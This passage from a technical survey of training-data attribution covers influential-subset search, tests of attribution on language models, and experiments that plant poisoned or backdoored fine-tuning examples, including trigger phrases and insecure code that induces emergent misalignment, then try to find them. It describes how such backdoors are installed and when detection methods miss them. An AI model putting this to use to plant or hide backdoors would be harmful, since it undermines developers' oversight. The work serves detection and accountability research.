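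The leverage correction doesn't solve masking, where influential examples hide one another's effects. In another test by Huang and colleagues, ten points lay far to the right of the other 1,000. The fitted slope was 0.52 with the ten points and −0.99 without them. Removing any one of the ten changes little because the other nine keep the fitted line nearly unchanged. Even with the leverage correction, selecting points by score gave a mixture of outlying and ordinary points, and removing these did not change the slope's sign.

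*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in linear regression, removing ten identical copies of an example, each with a leverage of 0.09, has 91 times the effect of removing one. The paper also describes cancellation, in which the two examples with the largest individual effects partly undo each other, so removing both changes the prediction less than removing only one.

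A greedy search handles many of these cases. It removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates every score and repeats. In the masking test, it found exactly the ten outlying points. But it never restores an example it has removed, so it fails if the most influential single example isn't part of the most influential set.

For example, suppose a model predicts the output as a slope times the input. Two training examples have input 3 and output 10, one has input 1 and output 9, and four have input 1 and output 0. The fitted slope is 3, and the auditor wants to know whether removing two examples could bring it below 2.

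| Examples removed | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| One (3, 10) | 2.79 |
| The (1, 9) | 2.73 |
| The (1, 9) and one (3, 10) | 2.31 |
| Both (3, 10)s | 1.80 |

The greedy search removes the example (1, 9) first because it has the largest effect on its own. The best result it can then reach with a second removal is 2.31, so it wrongly reports that two removals are not enough. Sorting the examples by their original influence scores gives the same wrong pair.

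### An exact search for one coefficient

For a single regression coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, found a fast method that always finds the best set. It uses the Newton step from the previous section, which is exact here. When the auditor removes a set S, the coefficient falls by

fall = Σ_{i∈S} wᵢ / (T − Σ_{i∈S} cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is an example's input times its prediction error (the output minus the prediction), cᵢ is its input squared, and T is the sum of c over all the data. The denominator is the curvature that remains after the removal. A set can therefore be influential because its members pull strongly on the slope or because the remaining data constrain the slope only weakly.

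The algorithm starts with a guess, η, of 0. It ranks the examples by wᵢ + ηcᵢ, takes the top k, calculates the fall that removing them causes and uses it as the next η. It stops when the set no longer changes. In the seven-point example, the point (1, 9) has w = 6 and c = 1, and each point at (3, 10) has w = 3 and c = 9. The first round picks (1, 9) and one of the points at (3, 10), for a fall of 9/13, or 0.69. With η at 0.69, each point at (3, 10) scores 9.2 and (1, 9) scores only 6.7, so the second round picks both points at (3, 10). Removing them lowers the slope by 6/5, from 3 to 1.8. The third round picks the same two points, so the algorithm stops.

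Finding the best 100,000 examples out of a million took less than a fifth of a second, so Konrad and Kuschnig could check how well greedy searches do on real data. In a microcredit trial in Mongolia, the greedy search could not undo a bad early choice and kept underestimating the largest possible effect as it removed more households. Huang and colleagues had found no realistic dataset where a greedy search with exact single-example effects failed, but they only asked whether removing a very small fraction of the examples could flip a sign.

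Konrad and Kuschnig found that greedy searches usually came close to the largest possible effect, but often chose different examples from those in the set that produces it. This difference matters much more to an auditor who plans to hold the examples' contributors responsible than to a developer who only wants to know how fragile a result is.

### Why a positive finding counts for more

If refitting the model without a set of examples reverses the result, it doesn't matter how the auditor found the set. Even badly flawed attribution scores can lead the auditor to such a set, and the refit measures the effect of removing it. A smaller set may also reverse the result, so the size of this set is an upper bound on the smallest number of examples whose removal would do so.

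Refitting the model without the selected examples is essential, because the predicted change can be badly wrong. In a more complex model of seven microcredit trials, Broderick and colleagues looked for observations whose removal would lower an estimate of how much the effect varied between countries. The scores predicted that removing 177 observations would lower the estimate from −2.31 to −4.07 on a log scale, but refitting without them raised it to −0.15.

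A failed search proves much less than a successful one. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) presents algorithms that look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip one prediction, and they return an empty set when they don't find one. Such a set may still exist, because masking or a poor early choice could have made the algorithms miss it.

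To show that no small set changes the result, an auditor needs a proof that covers every such set. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) reported that this was still a serious computational problem for regressions with three or more input variables. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) then showed how to calculate an upper limit on how much removing any set of a given size could change a coefficient.

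They applied the new algorithm to a study of whether democracies publish more accurate economic growth figures than dictatorships do. Earlier searches had found that removing 2.8% of the 3,895 observations reversed the conclusion. With the new algorithm, they proved that removing 0.7% or less could not, so the smallest set that would reverse it contains between 0.7% and 2.8% of the observations. For another regression, with 4,543 observations, the search and the proof both gave five, so five is the exact minimum.

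These proofs depend on the algebra of linear regression. The algorithm also stores three tables with a row and a column for every example. For a million passages of text, the tables would take about 24 terabytes at eight bytes per number.

### What carries over to neural networks

The same search works with influence scores from a neural network, but refitting means retraining, which takes far more compute and gives noisy results. Hu and colleagues tested a small network on handwritten digits and averaged five trained models to reduce the noise. At every set size they tried, a greedy search that updated its scores found more influential sets than sorting the examples once. But the full greedy search retrains all five models after each removal. Finding a set of 250 examples this way would take 1,250 training runs, so they used approximations even for their small network.

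Noise also makes a single retraining run inconclusive. *f-INE* (2025) therefore defines a set's influence by how easily a statistical test can tell models trained with the set from models trained without it. The auditor trains many models, leaving the set out of about half of them, and checks whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

The search can produce many candidate sets, which makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests 100 sets that have no effect at the usual 5% significance level, about five will seem influential by chance. Retraining with new random seeds for the sets that seem influential would remove most of these false alarms.

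Negative findings become even weaker evidence. On the invented curve for the poisoning attack in the previous section, removing 50 of the 250 poisoned documents lowers the rate of gibberish only from 99.9% to 92%, while removing 100 lowers it to 8%. An auditor who allowed at most 50 removals would miss the attack even with perfect attribution scores. A larger limit might reveal it, but the auditor would have no obvious reason to choose one.

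Refitting is still easy for the simple statistical models that rank chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, users choose between two chatbots' replies, and their votes are turned into a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. In both votes, the model that moved into first place had lost to a much weaker one.

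The ranking uses only the names of the two models and the winner from each vote, so another vote with the same names and winner would have had the same effect. Those two votes determined the ranking only because it was nearly a tie, so it would be unfair to blame the people who cast them.

### From an influential set to a contributor

In the example with a thousand values, suppose ten different contributors each supplied one 12. Removing any one of them leaves the mean at +0.009, so no single contributor determines its sign. A search would return two of the ten, but removing any other two would also change the sign. If one contributor had supplied all ten, removing that contributor would change the mean to −0.1. The search would return the same two values in both cases, so the auditor has to look up who supplied them.

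The auditor also has to check whether the set's influence is unusual, because some set is always the most influential. Konrad and Kuschnig (*Testing Most Influential Sets*, 2025) developed a test for this in linear regression. They set the suspicious examples aside, divide the rest of the data into blocks and find the most influential set in each block. From these they estimate how large the maximum influence would normally be in a dataset of the full size.

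Whether removing a set of examples reverses a conclusion is a poor guide to whether the set's influence is excessive. In a dataset of 20,800 law students, removing 77 changed one coefficient from −0.04 to +0.11, but under the test their influence was not unusually large. Removing another set of only 17 students didn't change the sign, but their influence was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.019).

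Even excessive influence doesn't imply bad data. Among measurements of 1,295 sparrows, one bird almost completely hid the relationship between head size and leg length, probably because someone had entered its two measurements in the wrong columns. The Seychelles also had excessive influence, on a finding that rugged terrain helps African economies. Its data may be accurate, but a tiny island nation is perhaps a poor basis for a claim about a continent.

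A shared source is a more specific clue. If a website with 1% of the data supplied 15 of the 20 examples in an influential set, chance is a very unlikely explanation. There may still be an innocent explanation, such as the site being the only source on the subject of the query. The auditor can then test the site specifically by measuring the effect of removing everything it supplied.

An auditor could also search for influential contributors by considering only sets made up of whole contributions. With 1,000 contributors, there are 1,000 single removals and 499,500 pairs, few enough to score them all and then retrain without the most suspicious ones. This would catch a contributor whose many weak examples matter only together, but it would miss the attack described earlier, which was spread over 250 websites.

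## Tests of attribution on language models with known training data

An auditor can rarely retrain a large language model to check influence scores, whereas refitting a regression without a suspicious set takes seconds. Researchers have therefore tested the scores on language models whose relevant training data they already knew or had removed. These tests can check whether the scores find text relevant to a behavior, rank the effects of removing data correctly, and predict the size of those effects. Most of the evidence on language models is about finding relevant text, and a method that does this well can still rank removal effects badly.

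### Searching large models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues scored the influence of training text on four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. Influence roughly followed a power law, so a small fraction of the text accounted for most of it, but no handful of passages accounted for most of it alone. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), explains that any one passage had much less influence than the information content of a typical sentence, so the models didn't appear to be reciting individual examples.

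The scores also depended heavily on word order. A passage got a significant influence score only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a page stating that the capital of France is Paris could score highly, while one stating that Paris is the capital of France might score close to zero. This may reflect how the models learn, or the scores may miss some of the influence passages have. The researchers never retrained the models without the passages, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

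Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched much more data for a smaller model. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text, then used TrackStar to score all 365 million passages for 5,415 facts. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. For comparison, they ranked the passages with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that counts the words a passage shares with the query, giving rare words more weight.

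| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was clearly better at finding passages that state the fact. For the last column, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it more than twice as much as keyword search's did. In a smaller test on Wikipedia, the sentences TrackStar retrieved had more effect than those a reference dataset listed as stating the fact.

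This extra step measures how the finished model responds to seeing a passage again, not how the model would differ if it had never trained on that passage. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training might therefore have almost no effect now. The test also favors gradient methods, because what they estimate is close to the effect of one more training step. Chang and colleagues used it because repeating pretraining at this scale was not feasible.

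Their results also show that a small test can make a method look much better than it is at full scale. TRAK, which had done well in earlier work, achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each query had 300 irrelevant candidates. (This measure is 1 if a supporting sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.) TRAK's score fell to 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates.

### Removing a property from the training data

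A passage that states a fact isn't necessarily where the model learned it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, addressed this problem by removing the relevant text and training again. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Separate the training sentences that have a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern, from the rest.
2. Train one model on all the sentences and another without the separated ones.
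3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Score the training sentences for those questions and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The models followed the designs of GPT-2 small and medium, which have at most a few hundred million weights. They trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Another model, used only for facts, trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. To limit computation, the researchers scored a sample of about 5 million sentences instead of the whole corpus.

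Removing the grammatical patterns from the training data usually lowered the models' accuracy on them. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the larger models still did well on "there are" with words like "few", perhaps because the filter had missed some examples.

Facts were much harder to remove. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with sentences that mentioned only one of them if it was fairly rare. The full Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported, and only 261 of these were lost after filtering, so the sentences that seemed to teach a fact were not essential for most of the facts the model knew. The other facts may have survived because the filter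 missed some ways of naming an entity, or because the model could guess the answer from other text.

The table shows the share of filtered sentences in the top ten for the best of three attribution methods: gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (a simpler version of EK-FAC). The grammar results are for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Best attribution method | BM25 |
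|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | lower |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | lower |
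| Facts, Wikipedia | same kind of pair | 26% | lower |

Even 26% is far better than chance, since very few of the 5 million sentences mention both entities in a given fact. But an auditor who looked at the top ten sentences for a fact would typically find only two or three that mention both, and could not easily tell whether the others had influenced the model.

Most of the others mentioned only one of the two entities. For the Wikipedia model and K-FAC, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one and 19% mentioned both. Some of this influence may be real. Mentions of France are far more common than sentences that link it with Paris, and the model may learn from these mentions that "France" is often a good answer.

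Some of this is probably a scoring error. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. A newspaper archive full of datelines could therefore get much of the credit for a model's answers about geography.

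The scoring method also makes the comparison with keyword search harder to interpret. The researchers ranked each training sentence by its score for the correct sentence minus its score for the incorrect one, which cancels out the words those two sentences share. For a reflexive pronoun, BM25 then searches for "himself" rather than "herself", which is nearly all it needs. But when the sentences state a fact, it searches for "France" rather than "Germany" and ignores "Paris". BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers ranked training sentences by their score for the correct sentence alone.

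An auditor often won't have an incorrect version of the sentence, and so can't subtract its scores. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, scores for the correct sentence alone were not enough to find the relevant text. The results also come from training with only one random seed, so the exact percentages could change in another run.

### Influence from text that never states the behavior

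The one-entity sentences raise the question of whether text can shape a behavior without showing it, which matters for assigning blame. The retraining experiment by Dai and colleagues is strong evidence that it can. They used a filter to set aside sentences that directly showed a grammatical pattern, and removing the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences still lowered accuracy. The tests used 270 models with 67 million weights each.

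One pattern concerned sentences like "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her", where "herself" would be wrong. The influential sentences included "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him." This sentence also contains a clause starting with "that" and uses the ordinary pronoun "him" rather than a reflexive one, though its structure is different. For most patterns, the influential sentences met some of the filter's structural conditions much more often than random sentences did.

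Removing the sentences chosen for a grammatical pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for the other patterns, so their effect was largely specific to that pattern.

Sentences that directly showed a pattern made up a median of 5.7% of its 60,000 most influential sentences. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the indirect ones. Direct examples may still teach at least as much, because many of them stayed in the training data and may have made up for the missing ones. The researchers also didn't check the indirect sentences by hand, so the filter may have missed a few direct examples.

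A publisher can't prove that it had no influence on a behavior by using keyword search or by showing that its pages never mention the behavior. When Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test questions, accuracy fell less than when they removed the influential ones.

But these findings are also a reason not to blame a contributor for a high score alone. The measured effect came from tens of thousands of sentences combined, and one website might have supplied only a few of them. Whoever wrote about Louise and Warren also had no reason to expect the sentence to affect a model's use of "herself". An auditor who wants to hold someone responsible for a harmful behavior needs further evidence, such as text that shows the behavior or signs that the contributor meant to cause it.

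In a similar case from TrackStar's results, the top passage for the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was a biography of a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed the city from the name. If so, the professor's biography may have influenced the answer even though it contains no information about Shumye's death.

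### Repeated facts and lookalike text

Keyword search did better than attribution in some tests and worse in others, partly because the tests differed in how many words the query shared with the answer's source. To reduce this overlap, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) changed names in the training text of their attribution benchmark, *DATE-LM*, such as replacing Microsoft with Google. With a model of 8 billion weights, the keyword search method BM25 placed 31% of the relevant text in its top 50 results, while gradient similarity, an attribution method, placed 63%. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts also reached 63%, and it doesn't require gradients.

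The benchmark also tests whether attribution can find fewer than 100 unsafe training examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. LESS, a gradient method designed for choosing fine-tuning data, scored 0.63 with the 8-billion-weight model. When the harmless data included safe refusals of toxic requests, its score fell to 0.37, and the score for comparing internal representations fell from 0.99 to 0.59. The score for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe content, only fell from 0.83 to 0.82.

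In a contributor audit, an annotator who wrote careful refusals of toxic requests could appear to be a source of the toxicity, because the refusals closely resemble the unsafe examples. An auditor can catch such mistakes by reading the top-scoring examples, but catching them is much harder when only each contributor's total score remains.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* examines one cause of failure at a time. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the fine-tuning documents. For each fact with N supporting documents, the researchers measured the share of those documents that ranked in the top N.

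When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 90% to under 10%, and EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the query reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

Part of the trouble comes from the usual loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, then

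gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

When the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is a hundredth as large as that of the negative log-odds. The words that state a fact the model has learned well therefore contribute almost nothing to a document's score. Averaging over every token in the document reduces their contribution further.

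The researchers replaced the loss with the negative log-odds and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share that the gradient dot product found in one test with lookalike documents rose from 1% to 100%. Each method's average improvement ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

Changing the loss also helped in a retraining test on a separate benchmark of facts. Removing TRAK's top-ranked documents lowered accuracy by 8% with its usual scores and by 40% with the new loss. The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of attribution method. But the best number of tokens to average varied between tasks, and an auditor without known answers would have no obvious way to choose that number.

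Researchers have tested whether attribution can find relevant training text for fairly large models. Ruis and colleagues, as cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. The documents supporting a fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. Grosse and colleagues studied a larger model, with 52 billion weights, but they judged its influential passages mainly by reading them, without knowing which text was responsible. Tests that also use retraining to confirm that the text mattered have used far smaller models.

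### Disagreement between methods

If different methods gave similar rankings, an auditor could worry less about which one to choose. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion weights. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. The researchers fine-tuned each model on five datasets and ranked 1,000 random documents from each dataset.

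Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. Even among gradient methods, adding curvature could change the ranking almost completely. Some of this disagreement probably involved irrelevant documents, since most random documents have little to do with a given query. However, the pattern was broadly similar under a measure that gives more weight to the top of each ranking.

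The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Between methods from different families, accuracy exceeded 65% only for comparisons of word overlap with text embeddings; guessing would give 50%. These accuracies may overstate agreement because the test fits a separate weight for each query. That weight can be negative, so a method that ranked every pair in the opposite order would count as a perfect predictor.

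Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could exploit this disagreement by picking whichever method supports their claim. A vendor seeking payment and a developer trying to avoid paying could each find a published method that favors their side. The study included no retraining without selected documents, so it can't show which side would be right.

### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

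An audit of realized influence depends on what happens when the data is removed. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this by fine-tuning four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They used EK-FAC to find examples that should make a model more likely ("helpful") or less likely ("harmful") to decline unanswerable questions. They then took 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from either end of the ranking and retrained without those examples, with their weight doubled, or with their responses rewritten. All the runs for a model used the same data order.

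Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. It often worked no better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes had the opposite of the predicted effect. Trying other weights didn't solve the problem. Rewriting the responses to encourage or discourage declining worked much better, and rewriting the selected examples generally had more effect than rewriting random ones.

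The researchers repeated the experiment for refusals of dangerous requests, using the model with 7 billion weights. The table shows its scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A higher score means a safer model. With the data unchanged, the model scored 0.841.

| Change | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
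| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

According to the influence scores, deleting the helpful examples should have made the model less safe and deleting the harmful ones should have made it safer, but both deletions gave the same result. Doubling the weight of the helpful examples lowered the safety score and doubling the weight of the harmful ones raised it, the opposite of what was predicted. These differences are small and may be noise, in which case the examples at the two extremes of the ranking had no clear effect on this measure.

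The last row shows that the same examples could do great damage if their responses were different. This can help a developer decide which examples to edit, but it shows what contributors could have done to the model by writing something else, not their realized influence, so nobody should pay or blame them for it.

Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5% of the data and got clear effects for every pattern. One likely reason is that their models learned grammar only from the scored corpus. Luo and colleagues started from pretrained models, which may already have learned when to refuse, and the other 97.5% of the fine-tuning data may have taught much the same thing. If so, deletion had weak effects partly because other data taught the same behavior, not just because the scores failed.

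Quirke and colleagues saw a clear effect in a 7-billion-parameter model when they removed the tokens that MAGIC scored highest. They removed a larger share of the data and used a more accurate method. Their choice to measure the loss may also have mattered, because the loss can reveal changes too small to alter a model's decision to refuse.

Choosing training data by estimated influence can also work worse than choosing it at random. In a DATE-LM test, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on examples that gradient similarity had picked for a general-knowledge exam. The model scored 58.4%, compared with an average of 60.2% for random examples. The test involved adding data, so an attribution method could still rank the effects of removing data well, but the result shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a useful example.

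Researchers have directly tested the ranking of removal effects on models with up to about 7 billion weights, but only in fine-tuning or very short training runs. The dattri-LLM test of removing single passages is the closest to an audit, and its best rank correlation at that size was 0.63. The pretraining experiments by Dai and colleagues used models about a hundredth of that size and compared large groups, but did not rank the effects of individual contributors.

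### Predicting the size of an effect

A good ranking is not enough to divide a payment. Suppose three contributors have influence scores of 3, 2 and 1 and removal effects of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01. The scores rank the contributors correctly, but a developer who paid in proportion to them would give the first contributor half the money instead of about 91%, its share of the summed removal effects.

Chang, Sindlinger and Dai, with their colleagues, all scaled the training gradients. Scaling made the searches work, but it also removes information needed to estimate the size of effects. In the 8-billion-weight model, the search found a supporting passage for 39.3% of the facts with scaling and 1.5% without it. Dai and colleagues caution that their retraining results don't show that the scores predict how much accuracy will fall.

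None of these language-model experiments compares the predicted and measured sizes of a removal effect. The clearest successes at predicting size are in much simpler models, such as Koh and Liang's digit classifier. MAGIC's predictions for an image classifier correlated closely with the measured losses, but the correlation would have been just as high if every predicted change had been half its true size.

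An auditor could calibrate the scores by retraining a model without a few contributors' data and comparing the measured effects with the predictions. This would work only if the same correction applied to the other contributors, which is doubtful when some contributors' data is duplicated by others much more than the rest. For a contributor with a lot of money at stake, directly measuring the effect of removing their data would be safer, if the developer can afford the training runs.

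## Tests that plant poisoned examples and try to find them

To find sabotage, an attribution method only has to rank the harmful examples near the top, where the auditor can read them. It doesn't have to estimate the size of their effects accurately. Researchers test this by planting examples that cause a bad behavior in the training data, training a model on that data, and counting how many of the planted examples the method ranks highly.

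The difficulty of finding poisoned examples depends mostly on whether the auditor has seen the model misbehave. An auditor who has a bad reply can use it as the query. Otherwise, the auditor has to look for training examples or inputs that seem abnormal, without knowing what the abnormality will look like.

### Tracing a known bad reply

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples, 250 of which they planted. In one test, the planted examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. In another, the planted examples installed a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Both attacks worked on at least 99% of the relevant test prompts. A third test mixed 100 false statements into 1,000 examples.

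The researchers' own method, RepT, compares what happens inside the model on each training example with what happens on the bad reply:

1. Record the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the last token of the prompt.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the reply. This describes how the model's internal state would have to change to make that reply more likely.
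3. Join the two lists of numbers into one.
4. Rank the training examples by the cosine similarity between their lists and the list for the bad reply.

The table shows the percentage of top-ranked examples that were planted, for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The false statements gave the wrong chemical symbol for silver.

| Method | Harmful replies, top 10 | Harmful replies, top 250 | Backdoor, top 250 | False statements, top 100 |
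|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.1 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 34.7 |
| TracIn | 3.5 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 36.7 |
| TracIn with normalized gradients | 63.5 | 18.8 | 6.8 | 24.3 |
| LESS | 90.4 | 24.0 | 7.2 | 17.7 |
| LoGra | 20.6 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| RepT | 99.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 93.9 |
| Expected from guessing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

RepT found nearly all the planted examples, while the gradient methods did little better than chance on the backdoor. RepT also worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, where 98.5% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS.

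However, RepT's score measures how closely a training example resembles the query, not how the model would behave without that example. In these tests, high scores pick out examples that cause the behavior because the planted examples also closely resemble the query. In other cases, RepT could give high scores to examples that resemble the query but didn't cause the behavior. The tests also didn't include retraining the model without the examples that RepT found.

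### Why the size of a gradient misleads

The gradient methods did poorly partly because a method that multiplies raw gradients tends to favor short replies, regardless of their content. The loss on a reply is an average over its tokens, so its gradient is also an average. If every token's gradient has length 1 and they all point in unrelated directions, the average has length 0.5 over 4 tokens but only 0.1 over 100. Li and colleagues found much larger gradients for some of the shortest replies in their data.

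The gradients of planted replies probably shrink to almost nothing once the backdoor works reliably, as they do for well-learned facts. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022). It makes the examples that did the most damage look unimportant in the finished model.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, renormalized influence, scales each gradient to length 1 before comparing them. Suppose the query gradient has length 1, and a poisoned example's gradient points in the same direction but has length 0.002. An unrelated clean example's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of only 0.1 with the query gradient. The raw scores are 0.002 for the poisoned example and 0.1 for the clean one, so the clean example ranks higher. After normalization, the scores are 1 and 0.1. They report that renormalizing often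 improved influence estimation by a factor of ten or more, both in ordinary settings and under attack.

In the harmful-reply test, normalization raised the share of planted examples in TracIn's top 10 from 3.5% to 63.5%. It made almost no difference in the backdoor test, because the poisoned examples were mostly ordinary text with a small change, and their gradients mostly pointed in the same directions as those of ordinary text. Normalization made TracIn worse at finding the false statements, possibly because they were single sentences and TracIn's bias toward short replies had helped find them.

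Losing information about effect sizes matters less here than in an audit of realized influence, because the auditor only wants a list of suspect examples.

### Innocent examples with the same trigger

A year later, Li and colleagues ran a harder backdoor test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts with a wrong answer. Another 500 examples had the same phrases in other contexts with correct answers, so an auditor who only searched for the trigger would find as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

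The trained model gave the wrong answer on 81% of the prompts meant to activate the backdoor. For each method, the researchers removed the 500 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model and tested it again. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Method | Behavior measure | Poisoned share of the 500 | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | raw score for the wrong answer | 84% | 5% |
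| TracIn | loss on the whole reply | 50% | 56% |
| Similarity of internal representations | none | 49% | 57% |
| Gradient similarity | raw score for the wrong answer | 22% | 80% |
| LESS | raw score for the wrong answer | 21% | 81% |
| Random choice | none | 11% | 81% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | none | 100% | 5% |

With a suitable behavior measure, TracIn did as well as an auditor who already knew which examples were poisoned. This is much stronger evidence than a good ranking alone, because retraining without the suspected examples measured the joint effect of removing them. TracIn's advantage over gradient similarity may come from its use of several checkpoints, some saved before the model had fully learned the backdoor.

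About 21% of the examples that representation similarity picked were innocent uses of the trigger, twice the rate for random choice. TracIn with the better measure picked only 0.1%. RepT was not part of this comparison, but half of its list comes from the same kind of internal representation. An auditor who relied on representation similarity could accuse contributors who had used the trigger innocently.

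The choice of measure mattered because the poisoned examples had correct explanations and differed only in the final answer, a difference that is diluted when the loss is averaged over the whole reply. In a related test without a trigger, 500 examples had wrong answers and another 500 had explanations copied from other questions. Measures based on the answer worked well for finding the wrong answers but poorly for finding the copied explanations, while the reverse was true of the loss on the explanation. An auditor therefore needs to know fairly precisely what went wrong before choosing a measure.

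The query also has to contain both the trigger and the wrong answer. TracIn's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.87 with both, 0.31 without the trigger, and 0.06 with the trigger but the correct answer. Random ranking gives about 0.1. If users report wrong answers but nobody has noticed the phrase that triggers them, attribution will probably miss most of the poison.

The results also varied between models. TracIn did about as well on Gemma-2-9B, but it reached only 0.46 on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned a weaker backdoor. Representation similarity reached 0.63 on that model.

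### Querying for a trait

A single bad reply contains many details unrelated to what makes it bad. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the reply to training text on generic subjects such as legal terms and tax relief.

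The alternative replaces the loss on the reply with a measure of the trait. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery. This measure is the strength of the activations in that direction, and the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or code with security holes. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models less malicious, and concept influence generally worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training only on the highest-scoring examples made the models more malicious. For the insecure code, it raised the malice score from about 1 to roughly 10 out of 100.

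This shows that some bad examples matter far more than others, but it doesn't test whether an auditor can find rare ones, since picking at random would be right half the time. A test on real conversations came closer, using a dataset that was about 2–3% toxic. Training a model on all of it gave a malice score of about 2.3, while training on the 5% that looked safest gave 0.8 with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. The best method here compared each example's activations with the trait's direction. It needed no gradients and was about 20 times faster than influence functions.

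### Harm from data that looks harmless

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied a behavior that resembles its cause even less. Models fine-tuned on insecure code can start to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. They collected such answers from two misaligned models and compared the answers' gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples.

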